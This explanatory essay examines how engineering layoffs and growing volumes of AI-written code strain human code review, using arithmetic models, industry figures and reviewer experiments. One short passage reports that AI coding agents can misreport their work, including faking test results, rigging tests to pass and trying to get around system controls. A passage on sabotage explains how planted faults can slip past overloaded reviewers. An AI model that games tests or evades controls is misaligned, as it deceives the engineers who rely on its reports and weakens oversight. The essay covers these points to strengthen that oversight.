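# Oversight of AI-written code when engineers are laid off

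## What code review is for, and why it is under strain

In code review, someone other than the author reads a proposed change to a program before it is added to the shared version. The practice is standard at software companies. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes how it grew out of code inspection, a more formal procedure in which a group met to go through the code, with set roles such as moderator. In the last two years, AI models have come to write much of the code that reviewers read, while several large software companies have laid off engineers, who do the reviewing. The worry is that an organization with more code and fewer reviewers will miss faults it would once have caught, including faults inserted deliberately.

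### One change, from author to users

Suppose an engineer at an online shop wants to let customers pay with gift cards. She describes the feature to a coding agent (an AI model that can edit files and run programs by itself), which writes the code and some tests. She then opens a pull request, a proposed change shown as a list of added and removed lines, which waits for approval. Any problem she notices before opening it takes almost no effort to fix. How much she notices depends on whether she read what the agent wrote, and her colleagues can't easily tell if she did.

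A reviewer reads the code next. In the usual exchange, as Newman and colleagues describe it, software or the author picks one or more reviewers, who comment on particular lines. The author revises, and the reviewers accept the change, reject it or wait for another version. Reviewers can catch problems that no program checks for. For example, the feature may solve the wrong problem, or the shop's refund system may also write to gift-card balances, which the new code doesn't account for. A reviewer will spot that clash only if they know about the refund system.

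Automated tests usually start as soon as the pull request opens, so they run alongside the review. A test feeds the program a chosen input and compares the output with the expected answer. Tests are very good at finding crashes, damage to features that used to work, and wrong results in cases that someone thought to write down, but they don't check cases nobody thought of. If the agent misunderstood the task, the tests it wrote probably contain the same misunderstanding.

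After approval, the change merges into the shared version. Running the tests again at this point can catch a clash between two changes that each worked alone. Large services then release the new version gradually, for example to 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone, while engineers watch error rates, speed and sales. This works for faults frequent enough to visibly affect those measures. Suppose the gift-card code goes wrong in one purchase in 100,000, and the first stage of the release covers 20,000 purchases. The chance that the fault never occurs during that stage is about 82%. If it does occur, one odd balance among 20,000 purchases will probably go unnoticed.

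Engineers can limit the damage from a fault by rolling back, which means restoring the previous version, but only after a person or an alarm has found the fault. Rolling back also can't undo some kinds of damage, such as customers spending money from a wrong balance or card numbers leaking.

### Bugs, subtle defects and sabotage

An ordinary bug in the gift-card code might cause a crash whenever the card's balance is more than the price of the goods, and the first sensible test would find it.

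A subtle defect can pass the tests. Suppose a shop's code reads a card's balance, checks that it is large enough, and then subtracts the price. If a customer sends two purchases at nearly the same moment, both can read the old balance before either subtracts anything, so a $50 card buys $100 of goods. The tests pass because they make one purchase at a time, and each line looks reasonable on its own. The shop's best chance of catching the defect before release is a reader who thinks about timing. If nobody does, it becomes an escaped defect, one that gets past every check and reaches users.

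Sabotage is a harmful change that someone makes on purpose and disguises as ordinary work. The code can be identical to an accidental defect. An author who wanted free goods could write the same gift-card code as above and, if a reviewer objected, call it an oversight. But a saboteur can choose to put the fault where there are few tests and the reviewer knows little, and can keep it dormant until the gradual release is over. So a company that knows how many accidental defects its reviewers catch still doesn't know how many planted ones they would catch, though the number is probably lower.

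AI authors also produce flaws that fall between honest mistakes and sabotage. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) discusses accidental flaws, such as a misread requirement, separately from misaligned output, where the model does something other than what the person wanted. Its examples of the latter include incomplete work, faked test results and attempts to get around system controls. An agent that rigs a test to pass may not intend to harm the company, but it makes the test unreliable for everyone who later depends on it, and a reviewer who sees that all tests passed and skims the test files will miss the problem.

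### What else review does

The goals of code review that Newman and colleagues list include finding faults, spreading knowledge of the code, keeping team members aware of each other's work, and giving the team a sense of shared ownership. Someone who has reviewed the gift-card code can repair it when its author is asleep or has left the company. A layoff therefore removes a reviewer and also some of the knowledge that the remaining reviewers would have needed to ask that person for.

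Approval also makes a named person answerable for the change. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has said that the company still ensures a human is responsible for all the code it merges, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI President Greg Brockman says agentic coding tools went from writing 20%* (2026). Opinions differ on whether this requires a human to read the code. Newman and colleagues cite guidelines from Debian, a volunteer-run operating system, and OWASP, a software security foundation, that require human review of every pull request. They also cite the software company StrongDM, which tells its agents that humans must not review the code. Bodkin and colleagues argue that approval without comprehension is meaningless. That seems right about catching subtle defects but too strong about accountability, since a name on an approval still gives investigators someone to question.

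Code review also trains junior engineers, who learn a codebase and much of their craft from senior colleagues' comments on their work. In the summer of 2026, Newman and colleagues surveyed developers at a large multinational software company. Of the 322 who responded to the statement that review had become less valuable for learning new coding approaches, 50% agreed and 28% disagreed. The responses are opinions from developers of every age, so they are weak evidence about juniors in particular. But if review is becoming less useful for training, the harm will appear late, as a shortage of people who can review code.

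### How much of the code AI writes

Companies state the AI-written share of their code as a single percentage, and they do not count the same thing.

The best-known figure comes from Google, whose chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of its new code. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) gives 25% for 2024 and 50% for the autumn of 2025. *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (Kanchwala, 2026) gives the full phrase, which is that the code is AI-generated and approved by engineers. The phrase doesn't specify whether the unit is lines, characters or whole changes. In a podcast interview in June 2025, Pichai said that around 30% of code "uses AI-generated suggestions or whatever it is", according to a transcript on Amplenote. That is a different measure from code generated by AI, so some of the rise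 from 30% to 75% may come from the change in wording. By October 2026, Pichai thought the percentage no longer mattered much at Google, which now follows productivity and quality, as Fraga (2026) reports in *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz*.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, explains its count more fully than the others. Its *When AI builds itself* puts Claude's share of merged code at more than 80% as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure counts lines merged to production that the company can trace to Claude. Its leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but that estimate includes scripts and experimental code. Anthropic regards the 80% as conservative because its tracing has gaps and the remaining lines include files generated by other programs rather than written by people. The production figure is more useful for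 questions about review, since throwaway scripts seldom get a reviewer.

OpenAI's 80% figure is the least reliable. The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company's code* presents it as a measure of the company's own code, but allows that it might mean only that AI plays some part in most coding tasks. JBizNews' *OpenAI's Greg Brockman Says AI Went From Writing 20% To 80%* quotes Brockman as saying, at an event held by the investment firm Sequoia, that agentic tools went from 20% to "80% of your code" during December. That sounds like a remark about developers in general rather than a measurement of OpenAI's codebase.

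Some figures are higher but narrower in scope. Engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI told Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their*, that AI writes all of their code, but this figure covers only those engineers. Meta set a target for 65% of its engineers to use AI for more than 75% of the code they commit.

Outside these companies, the figures come mostly from surveys. *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (Cross, 2026) reports that a 2026 developer survey by JetBrains, which makes programming tools, put the AI-generated share of new code at 47%. Sonar, which sells code-checking software, surveyed 1,149 professionals and found an average of 42% for 2025, but its question covered code that AI "generated or significantly assisted". *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (EconoTimes, 2026) compares Sonar's result with Google's and concludes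 that nobody has measured the share for the industry as a whole.

Counts of pull requests avoid the guesswork but can miss AI-written code. Bodkin and colleagues found traces of AI use in 17.2% of pull requests in the second quarter of 2026, across the public repositories of 224 organizations that develop AI. This is a minimum, because an engineer who uses AI on their own machine and does not mention it leaves no trace. On GitHub, the platform that hosts most of the world's software projects, agents opened 110 million pull requests in September 2026 (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*). That was more than 40% of the total, up from 17% in March. These figures count only the requests that agents opened, and a request opened by a person may still contain only AI-written code.

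These percentages don't measure how much code reviewers have to read. If AI wrote 80% of an unchanged amount of code, reviewers would have the same number of lines to read as before. According to a guess in a post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, even a 90% share would make engineers less than twice as productive, because AI lets people generate a great deal of low-value code with little effort. That is a reason to discount claims about productivity, but reviewers still have to read the low-value code or decide not to.

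Volume is the better measure of the strain. At Anthropic, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, but it also reports that human review has become a bottleneck. It notes that developers on GitHub made roughly one billion commits (saved sets of changes) in all of 2025, and that by mid-2026 they and their agents were making 275 million a week.

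### The layoffs, and the argument over their cause

Amazon, Block, Cloudflare, Coinbase and Meta are among the technology companies that cut staff in 2025 and 2026. Oracle cut 21,000 employees and cited "the adoption and deployment of AI technologies", according to the trade publication Channel Dive. Cisco cut 4,000 in May 2026 while reporting record revenue of $15.8 billion, and its finance chief told analysts that the cuts were not meant to save money. These totals cover all kinds of staff, and it is mostly unknown how many of the people who left used to review code.

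People disagree about whether AI caused the cuts. In *Are Layoffs Really Because of AI?* (2026), a DevOps Paradox podcast episode that recounts the Cisco case, co-host Viktor Farcic calls AI a scapegoat. He argues that announcing layoffs makes a public company look as if it is struggling, so it needs a reason that sounds positive, and AI currently provides one. He grants that some companies really are cutting because of AI. In *Big Tech is laying off developers. My company just hired its first*, Collie (2026) treats the productivity gains as real and argues that if a team of ten can ship what twenty used to, large companies will shrink their teams. The Next Web suggests that companies may be cutting in anticipation of gains that have not fully arrived.

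These arguments all rest on motive and plausibility, and nobody in the exchange compares teams that shrank with similar teams that did not. Whatever the cause of the layoffs, the engineers who would have reviewed the code are gone, but the cause does affect what remains. A company that cut engineers because AI had taken over their work has a lot of AI-written code to check and probably some AI tools to help check it, while one that used AI as an excuse may have neither.

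Large technology companies are still hiring engineers, though probably fewer than in 2019. SignalFire, an investment firm that tracks technology jobs, found that engineers made up 55% of hiring at the largest technology companies, up from 46% in 2019, Channel Dive reports. Much of that rise comes from steeper falls in hiring for other roles, such as designers (down 48%) and product managers (down 39%). Overall technology hiring is at 75% of its pre-pandemic level. If both figures describe the same companies, the number of engineers hired is only about 10% below 2019 (0.75 × 55 ÷ 46 ≈ 0.90). Some smaller firms are hiring more developers. Collie's 50-person data consultancy hired its first software developer in January 2026 and a second in April, because one developer with AI could now do work that used to need a team.

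Hiring has fallen most sharply at entry level, where it is down 65% since 2019 at major technology companies, according to SignalFire. People with ten or more years of experience dominate the new hires. This may help code review in the short run, since experienced engineers tend to be better reviewers, but few people are now starting the careers that would make them experienced engineers.

Whether there is now too much code for reviewers to read is a separate question from whether layoffs have made the problem worse. An eightfold rise in code per engineer would strain review even at a company that had never laid anyone off, so overloaded reviewers don't by themselves show that layoffs did harm. Measuring the effect of layoffs would require comparing companies with similar growth in code but different levels of layoffs, or following one company closely from before a layoff until well after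 it.

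## How review capacity depends on staff, volume and defect rates

A small arithmetic model can separate the effect of more code from the effect of fewer reviewers. It uses an imaginary company with invented numbers, so the results show how these quantities depend on each other, not how large they are at any real company.

### Reading time per change

Suppose a company has 100 reviewers, each with 20 hours a month to read other people's code, and its engineers open 1,000 changes a month. Reviewers then have two hours for each change. Now suppose the company adopts coding agents, which triple the number of changes, and lays off a fifth of its reviewers. The table shows the minutes of reading time per change with neither the agents nor the layoffs, with only one of them, and with both.

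| | 100 reviewers | 80 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 changes a month | 120 | 96 |
| 3,000 changes a month | 40 | 32 |

Together, the layoff and the tripling of code cut reading time by 88 minutes. If the code triples first, the tripling accounts for 80 of those minutes and the layoff for 8. If the layoff comes first, it accounts for 24 and the tripling for 64. The split depends on the order because the two effects multiply, so proportions describe them better. The layoff cuts reading time by a fifth and the tripling cuts it by two-thirds, whichever comes first. A layoff would have to remove about 67 of the 100 reviewers to cut reading time as much as the extra code does.

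This assumes changes stay the same size. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper on human review of AI output, measures reviewers' load as the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs. If agents merely split the same work into three times as many pieces, the load hardly changes.

It also assumes that the 20 people who left did nothing but review. But the same developer can both write and review code, as *AI Slop and the Software Commons* (2026) points out. If the 20 also wrote their share of the changes and nobody made up for it, the remaining 80 would open 2,400 changes a month instead of 3,000, and reading time would stay at 40 minutes. So a layoff shortens reading time only if the company keeps up its output with fewer people, which is what a company plans to do when it cuts engineers because AI can do their work.

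### Defects that escape

The number of escaped defects depends on how much code reviewers read and how much they notice:

escaped defects = changes × defect rate × (1 − share read × share caught when read)

Suppose that before the team starts using agents, 5% of changes contain a defect, and reviewers read 90% of changes and catch 60% of the defects in those they read. They catch 27 of the 50 defects each month and miss 23. With agents, there are 3,000 changes a month with the same defect rate, but the 80 remaining reviewers read only 70% of them and catch 40% of the defects in those. They catch 42 of the 150 defects and miss 108.

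Reviewers now spend about 46 minutes on each change they read, down from 133. The share of faults they catch falls less steeply than the time because they find the easiest faults in the first minutes. In *Queue & AI*, a mathematical model of AI-assisted work, Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) also assume that the chance of missing an error drops quickly at first and then levels off.

Reviewers in the example catch 42 defects, up from 27. A manager who judges review by the number of defects it finds would conclude that it had improved, even though almost five times as many defects reach users. Naito warns of this too, because institutions respond to the errors they see.

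Most of the 85 extra escapes come from volume. The layoff removed 400 hours of reading a month, enough to cover another 525 changes at 46 minutes each. Those changes contain about 26 defects, and reviewers would have caught 10 or 11 of them, so by this count the layoff explains roughly an eighth of the increase. This estimate assumes all reading hours are equal, so it understates the damage if the people who left knew things that the remaining reviewers don't.

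AI-written code might also contain fewer defects than human code. To keep escaped defects at 23 under the weaker review, the average defect rate across all changes would have to fall to 23 ÷ (3,000 × 0.72), or about 1.1%, which is less than a quarter of the original rate. If people still wrote 1,000 of the changes and 5% of those had defects, 36 defects would escape from the human-written code alone, so the total would exceed 23 even if the AI-written code had no defects.

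Alternatively, the company could leave the defect rate at 5% and add another check after human review. That check would have to catch 79% of the defects that reviewers missed (1 − 23 ÷ 108). A check that catches 79% of all defects would be enough if its misses were independent of the reviewers' misses, but it would need a higher overall catch rate if it tended to miss the same defects they do.

### Why queues grow so fast near full load

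Changes also have to wait for a reviewer, and the wait depends on how busy reviewers are. A standard result from queueing theory, which Bartolucci and Vivo apply to AI-assisted work, gives the average wait when work arrives at random:

average wait = load ÷ (1 − load) × variability × average time per item

Load is the share of the reviewers' time that incoming work takes up. Variability measures how uneven the time per item is. If variability is 1 and reviews take an hour on average, a change waits one hour for review at 50% load, four hours at 80%, nine at 90% and 19 at 95%. At 100%, the queue grows without limit.

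The wait rises this steeply because work arrives unevenly and reviewers can't save idle hours from a quiet morning for a busy afternoon. When there is plenty of slack, they clear each burst of work before the next one arrives. Near full load, the next burst arrives while part of the last one is still waiting. The formula treats the whole team as one reviewer. A large pool of interchangeable reviewers would have shorter waits at the same load, but many changes need one of the two or three people who know that part of the code.

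A modest layoff can therefore delay reviews far more than the share of reviewer hours lost would suggest. If a team is at 80% load, losing a fifth of its reviewers brings it to 100%, and a four-hour wait for review grows indefinitely. A team at 40% load would rise only to 50% after the same cut and notice little difference.

AI assistance can lengthen queues even when it saves time on average. In an illustrative example, Bartolucci and Vivo compare manual tasks, which take an hour with little variation, with AI-assisted tasks, which average 51 minutes. Most assisted tasks need only a half-hour check, but in some an error escapes and the same team later has to make a long repair. If a task arrives every two hours on average, their formula gives a wait of 33 minutes for the manual team and 42 for the assisted one. Above roughly three tasks every four hours, the assisted team has the shorter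 wait, because a manual team that busy is close to overload and the average saving matters more. The effect depends on how often errors escape and how long repairs take, so a company has to track changes after approval to know whether AI assistance shortens or lengthens its queues.

Over several years, the growth rate of the review load matters more than the number of reviewers. Naito shows that if load grows by 30% a year, doubling review capacity delays overload by only 2.6 years. By the same formula, losing a fifth of the reviewers brings overload forward by about ten months. If load grew as fast as merged code per engineer at Anthropic, which rose eightfold in roughly two years, doubling the reviewers would delay overload by about eight months, and losing a fifth of them would bring it forward by less than three. Naito proposes limiting what enters review. The proposal was designed for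 patent offices and courts, which can't easily turn submitters away, and should be easier to apply at a company that controls its own agents.

### Waiting, reading less carefully, reading less

An organization with more code than it can review can let changes wait, read them less carefully or read fewer of them. Waiting works only when the excess is temporary. At two hours per change, the imaginary company needs 6,000 reading hours a month and has 1,600, so its backlog would grow by 2,200 changes every month. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load per reviewer and, when work exceeds it, slowing the system down, pausing low-priority agents or adding reviewers. This advice is sensible, but it requires managers to leave finished code unreleased or agents idle, even though the agents were bought for speed.

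Evidence from patent offices suggests that reviewers are less careful when they have less time. Each promotion cuts the hours a US patent examiner gets per application by roughly 10% to 15%, according to Wasserman's *Responses to Questions for the Record*. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, Frakes and Wasserman followed individual examiners through a series of promotions and found that they scrutinized applications less and granted more of them. Promotion also changes other things about a job, and patents aren't code, but the pattern appeared even among trained reviewers with a legal duty to be careful.

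*Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026) gives a formula for how much work gets checked when a team chooses to read less of it. Programs check a fixed share of the work, and people check as much of the rest as they have time for. If programs cover 20% and people can check half of what remains, 60% of the work gets a check. Doubling the volume lowers that to 40%, and also losing a fifth of the reviewers lowers it to 36%. The formula doesn't include how many errors the unchecked work contains. If reviewers are good at picking out the risky changes, skipping the rest does less harm than these percentages suggest.

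Bartolucci and Vivo find that a sensible reviewer under pressure will do some of both. In their model, a reviewer reads a change only if the chance that it contains an error is higher than

cost of delaying other work ÷ (effectiveness of review × loss if an error escapes)

As the queue grows, delay does more harm and the threshold for reading a change rises, so more changes go through unread and the others get less time. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's illustrations, risky changes become more common, which lengthens the queue and raises the threshold from about 11% to 33%. A reviewer following this rule would approve, unread, a change that she thought had a 30% chance of being wrong. She would do this because reading it would delay all the others, not because she was lazy or biased. A saboteur could exploit the rule by learning which changes look safe and hiding a fault in one of them. Bartolucci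 and Vivo suggest inspecting some changes at random.

Real organizations seem to mix these responses. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found longer waits and fewer comments on the code in open repositories, while the company in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) kept up by routing work around human reviewers. The practitioners in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) believe that heavy load also lowers reviewers' motivation, which would make their reading worse than having less time alone would.

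### Review as the bottleneck

*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) sets out a standard economic model of production in which one poor step can ruin the rest. The value of a product depends on the quality of every task multiplied together, so if each of ten tasks keeps 95% of the value, the product keeps about 60%. Adding mediocre workers to the chain can't make up for a bad one. When tasks follow one another, Kremer shows that the most skilled workers belong at the later stages, where a mistake wastes everything already done. Code review comes late, which is a reason to give it to the best engineers.

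Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, extend the model to workers who divide a fixed amount of time among several tasks. When a machine takes over some tasks, workers spend more time on the rest and do them better, and the remaining bottleneck tasks become more valuable. This is the best economic case for optimism about review, because the imaginary company's engineers could then review for more than 20 hours a month. To give each of 3,000 changes two hours, 100 engineers would need 60 hours a month each. If agents save every engineer 40 hours of writing, review can keep up with triple the code. After the layoff, each of the 80 remaining engineers would need 75 hours, so agents would have to save them 55. The company can use the time that AI frees to review more code or to reduce its payroll, but it can't use the same hours for both.

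Review also becomes more valuable as volume rises. Before the company used AI agents, its reviewers caught one defect for every 74 hours of reading. Now they catch one for every 38, because there are many more defects to find. On these numbers, the company is cutting reviewers when an hour of review catches almost twice as many defects as before. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, also identify code review as the bottleneck that limits what companies gain from AI agents.

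In Kremer's model, good work at one step makes good work at every other step more valuable. The model fits review imperfectly because reviewers partly substitute for good authors, since cleaner code leaves them less to catch. If the defect rate fell to the break-even 1.1%, the same reviewers would need about 180 hours to catch one defect, and cutting some of them might be reasonable. Whether a layoff is a mistake therefore depends heavily on how good the AI's code is.

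### Who saves and who pays

Checking can also cost more than a company is willing to spend. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) compares the cost of having AI do a task with that of having a person verify the result. The cost of automating falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying rises with the checker's wage and the time mistakes take to show, and falls with the checker's experience. A compiler, the program that turns code into something a machine can run, reports an error in milliseconds, but the gift-card defect that lets a customer spend the same balance twice might surface only when an accountant compares the books months later. Experienced people can foresee such problems sooner, but they cost more per hour.

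Catalini and colleagues argue that AI can do more tasks cheaply than people can afford to verify, and they expect this gap to widen. In their theory, companies profit from releasing the unverified work, although some of the risk falls on everyone else. They don't measure the cost of AI work or of verification, so the theory can't show how much of a real company's code falls in the gap.

Cutting reviewers looks better than it is because the wage saving appears in the accounts within a few quarters, while some of the extra defects won't surface until the following year. Even then, nobody will be able to say which defects a departed engineer would have caught, so a manager who has to justify the payroll can give an exact figure for the saving but can only guess at the harm.

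Some of the harm also never appears in the company's accounts. Suppose review costs $100 an hour and catches one defect every 38 hours, so each catch costs $3,800. If the average escaped defect does $8,000 of damage, with the company paying $2,000 and its customers $6,000, the review is worth more than it costs, but the company saves money by dropping it. Bartolucci and Vivo point out that AI-assisted work looks cheaper than it is when errors fall on customers, another team or a later reporting period.

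Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) analyze a similar imbalance in *The AI Layoff Trap*, where the loss is in consumer spending rather than from missed defects. A firm that replaces workers keeps all the savings on wages but shares the resulting loss of spending with its competitors. Firms therefore automate more than is best for them collectively, even if they all foresee the result. Missed defects probably distort decisions less, because they mostly harm a company's own customers, who can leave or sue. The comparison is closest for harms such as leaked card numbers, because the victims may never learn which company was at fault.

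Similar incentives exist inside the company. *AI Slop and the Software Commons* describes reviewers' time as a shared resource that code authors can use up, especially where the company rewards those authors for volume. Reviewers also have reasons to do less. In the model in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a worker who finds an error in AI output has to redo the task, which adds to the effort already spent on checking.

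Bastani and Cachon find that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI improves and errors become rare, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. If the only reward is a bonus for each defect caught, cutting the defect rate from 5% to 1.1% means the bonus must be about 4.5 times as large to buy the same effort. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that the cost grows without limit as AI approaches perfection, provided pay depends only on observed accuracy. A company can avoid relying on observed accuracy alone by planting known faults and rewarding reviewers for finding them, which also shows whether they are still reading the code.

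A good automated check weakens the case for keeping reviewers in another way. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organization that decides how much human skill to maintain alongside an automated checker. In the paper's illustration, improving the checker raises the share of errors caught from 86.8% to 99.3% while it is working. But the organization then stops paying for regular practice, and when the checker first fails, the organization's staff catch only 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% at an organization with the weaker checker. Its expected costs are still lower overall because it seldom needs the skills it stopped maintaining. Training new people after the failure doesn't protect the changes that arrive before they are ready.

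### Differences among reviewers and defects

The model treats all reviewers as equal, though they differ in what they know. Suppose ten of the 100 reviewers understand the payment system and six of them are among the 20 who leave. The company has lost 20% of its reviewers but 60% of those who understand payments. For this reason, Bartolucci and Vivo recommend measuring the capacity of the scarce experts instead of the headcount. A reviewer without that expertise may spend the full 32 minutes on a payment change and still not know that the refund system writes to the same balances. Laying off only people who rarely reviewed code would do less harm than the model predicts.

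Defects also differ widely in severity. A month in which 108 misspelled labels escape review is better than one in which a single fault exposes customers' card numbers. If hurried reviewers look for the most dangerous faults first, they may still catch them, and harm would rise more slowly than the number of escaped defects. But some serious faults, such as timing errors, can take an hour of thought to see, and reviewers with less time would miss those before they missed spelling mistakes. Whether the defect count overstates or understates the rise in harm therefore depends on what reviewers find when they read code.

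## Experiments on how well people find faults in code

The catch rates in the arithmetic model were invented, but researchers have measured real ones by planting faults in code and counting how many reviewers report. In a study published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven security holes. No developer found all seven, and those with more experience were not reliably better. Developers who reported more real holes also tended to report more that didn't exist, so some who looked skilled may just have been more willing to flag things.

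### Security flaws, warnings and checklists

In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues asked 146 participants, most of them software developers, to review a change of about 140 lines to a program that manages employees' vacations. For 80 of them, the code was open to SQL injection, a textbook attack in which someone types database commands into an ordinary input field. For the other 66, the code let employees buy a negative number of vacation days, so that the company would pay them instead of charging them. Both flaws come from a failure to check input, and the fix is much the same. Yet 52 of the 80 (65%) found the SQL injection flaw, while only 14 of the 66 (21%) noticed that employees could buy negative days.

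The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a security flaw, without naming the kind, and let those who had missed it look again. Of the 28 who had missed the SQL injection, 13 now found it, but only seven of the 52 who had missed the negative days found them. The warning helped people who already knew the attack, but 45 of the 66 reviewers never spotted the negative days, even though spotting them takes no special security training.

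In a follow-up, *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) gave 150 participants a 160-line code change that registers website users. The code wrote users' login details to an error log and protected passwords with MD5, an outdated scrambling method that attackers can break. The researchers gave one group no special instructions and told the other three to look for security flaws. Two of these three groups also got a checklist, one with 22 items and the other with only the seven relevant to this change.

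| Instructions | Found the login details in the log | Found the outdated method |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Look for security flaws | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| The same, with the 22-item checklist | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| The same, with the seven-item checklist | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

The instruction alone raised the share of flaws found from 12% to 54%. The paper's headline figure, that detection became eight times as likely, is a ratio of odds. The checklists made no significant further difference, although both had items that covered the two flaws. *Influences of developers perspectives on their engagement with security in code* tested a more indirect nudge, priming 124 freelance developers to think of themselves in terms of one of three identities before they reviewed code. The priming did not significantly change their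 reviews, and they paid attention to security only occasionally.

Telling people to think about security takes almost no effort, so it is an obvious measure for a company with too few reviewers. In *Less is More*, reviewers who received only that instruction still missed 46% of the security flaws. The code change they reviewed contained no other planted faults, so the experiment can't show whether people who concentrate on security miss more faults of other kinds.

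Reviewers' prior knowledge also made a difference. The only person who noticed the login details without any instruction worked at a bank that sends its staff warnings about this kind of mistake. Before the experiment, Braz and colleagues tried the task on two professional security engineers, who each found both flaws. Two people are too few to estimate a success rate, but a company that lays off its security specialists probably can't make up for the loss by asking everyone else to be careful.

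### Size, speed and order

The best experiment on the size of changes is in *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, by Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli. The 50 participants, 46 of them professionals, reviewed a 31-line change and then two larger ones, of 233 and 490 lines, all from a text editor they had never worked on. On average they found 59% of the defects in the small change and 35% in the larger ones.

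Part of that gap could come from the changes having different defects, so the researchers also compared a single kind of defect, where the code passes two values to a function in the wrong order. Reviewers found it 76% of the time in the small change. The 490-line change contained two such swaps, and people who read it as their first large change found each of them only about a third of the time. Fatigue seems to explain little of the difference, because the results were similar for those who read it last. Baum and colleagues could not tell whether the large changes overloaded reviewers or reviewers just put in less effort.

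The imaginary company's drop in catch rate from 60% to 40% is therefore plausible, although it came from shorter reading times, whereas this one came from larger changes. A real company may have both problems. At the company in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, AI increased the number of pull requests, and the added ones were larger.

Time spent reading predicted the number of defects found better than anything else the researchers measured. The average participant found about eight of the 22 defects in an hour of reading, and each extra 15 minutes was associated with roughly one more. This is only a correlation, since keen reviewers may both read for longer and read better. Even if the extra time did cause the gains, the average reviewer would need more than three extra hours at that rate to find every defect, and the gains would almost certainly shrink long before then.

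Guides to code review often recommend a maximum speed of a few hundred lines an hour. These limits come largely from a study by a company that sells review tools, and the results of Baum and colleagues give reason to doubt any fixed number. Their participants read the 490-line change at about 1,230 lines an hour and the 233-line change at about 520 (lines divided by average reading time), yet found 35% of the defects in each. The longer change included a lot of code that had only been moved, while the shorter one had more complicated logic. This comparison shows that lines per hour is a poor measure of how carefully someone is reading, but it can't show that speed is harmless, because the defects differed too.

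How reviewers divide their time may matter more than the total they spend. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* describes an eye-tracking experiment, and a later replication, in which people who spent longer on a first read through the whole code then found the defect sooner. Reviewers with a long queue of changes will be tempted to skip that first read because it produces no comments.

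*On the Optimal Order of Reading Source Code Changes for Review* (Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli) points out that review tools show files in alphabetical order, which leaves the reviewer to work out how they fit together. Many reviewers follow the order they are given. More than half of the reviews that Bacchelli (2022) describes began with the first file on the list, and almost 40% of moves between files went to the next one. The 50-person experiment also tested whether a better order helps. Reviewers found a median of 10.1 defects an hour with orders that should be easier to follow and 7.0 with harder ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Reordering files takes so little effort that it may be worth doing anyway.

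Reviewers can find some defects only by combining several parts of the code, such as the clash between gift cards and refunds described earlier. Baum and colleagues tested participants' working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. People with better working memory found somewhat more of these scattered defects, but no more of the other kinds. The correlation was 0.24, where 1 would be perfect agreement. It was also 0.24 for years of professional experience, and 0.31 for how often someone reviewed code. The height of the reviewer's screen had a similar correlation, 0.22. All of these relationships are too weak to be much help to a manager deciding which reviewers to keep.

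### Code by AI, and help from AI

The planted faults in these experiments were in code that people wrote. Reviewers might read AI-written code more suspiciously, or trust it too much. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of labelling code as AI-written from the effect of the code itself. They showed 32 practitioners four short Python files, all written by people before AI coding tools became common, and tracked the participants' eyes. They labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool, and the same passage carried the label for some participants and not for others.

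Participants spent longer looking at the labelled passages, up to 60% longer where the code was more complex. But their eye movements suggested that they read them no more thoroughly, and 20 of the 32 said they judged both kinds of code by the same criteria. Khojah and colleagues planted faults to make the task realistic but did not count how many the participants found. They cite earlier work in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more bugs, so looking longer probably helps somewhat. The extra attention may not last at a company where AI writes most of the code, because nearly every passage would carry the label.

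*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a larger experiment by Singh and colleagues, in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed code revision labeled as the work of a person or an AI. The label had no clear effect, but developers accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. This agrees with the results on large changes and suggests that the difficulty of the code matters more than what reviewers believe about its author.

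AI-written code might also be harder for people to understand. Borg and colleagues tested something close to this in *Echoes of AI* (2026), a controlled experiment in which developers changed code that other people had written with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* reports that the experiment found no maintainability penalty. This is good evidence that such code is not generally a mess, but only indirect evidence about review, because a developer can add a working feature without noticing a fault in the lines around it. The result also may not apply to code that an agent wrote with little human involvement.

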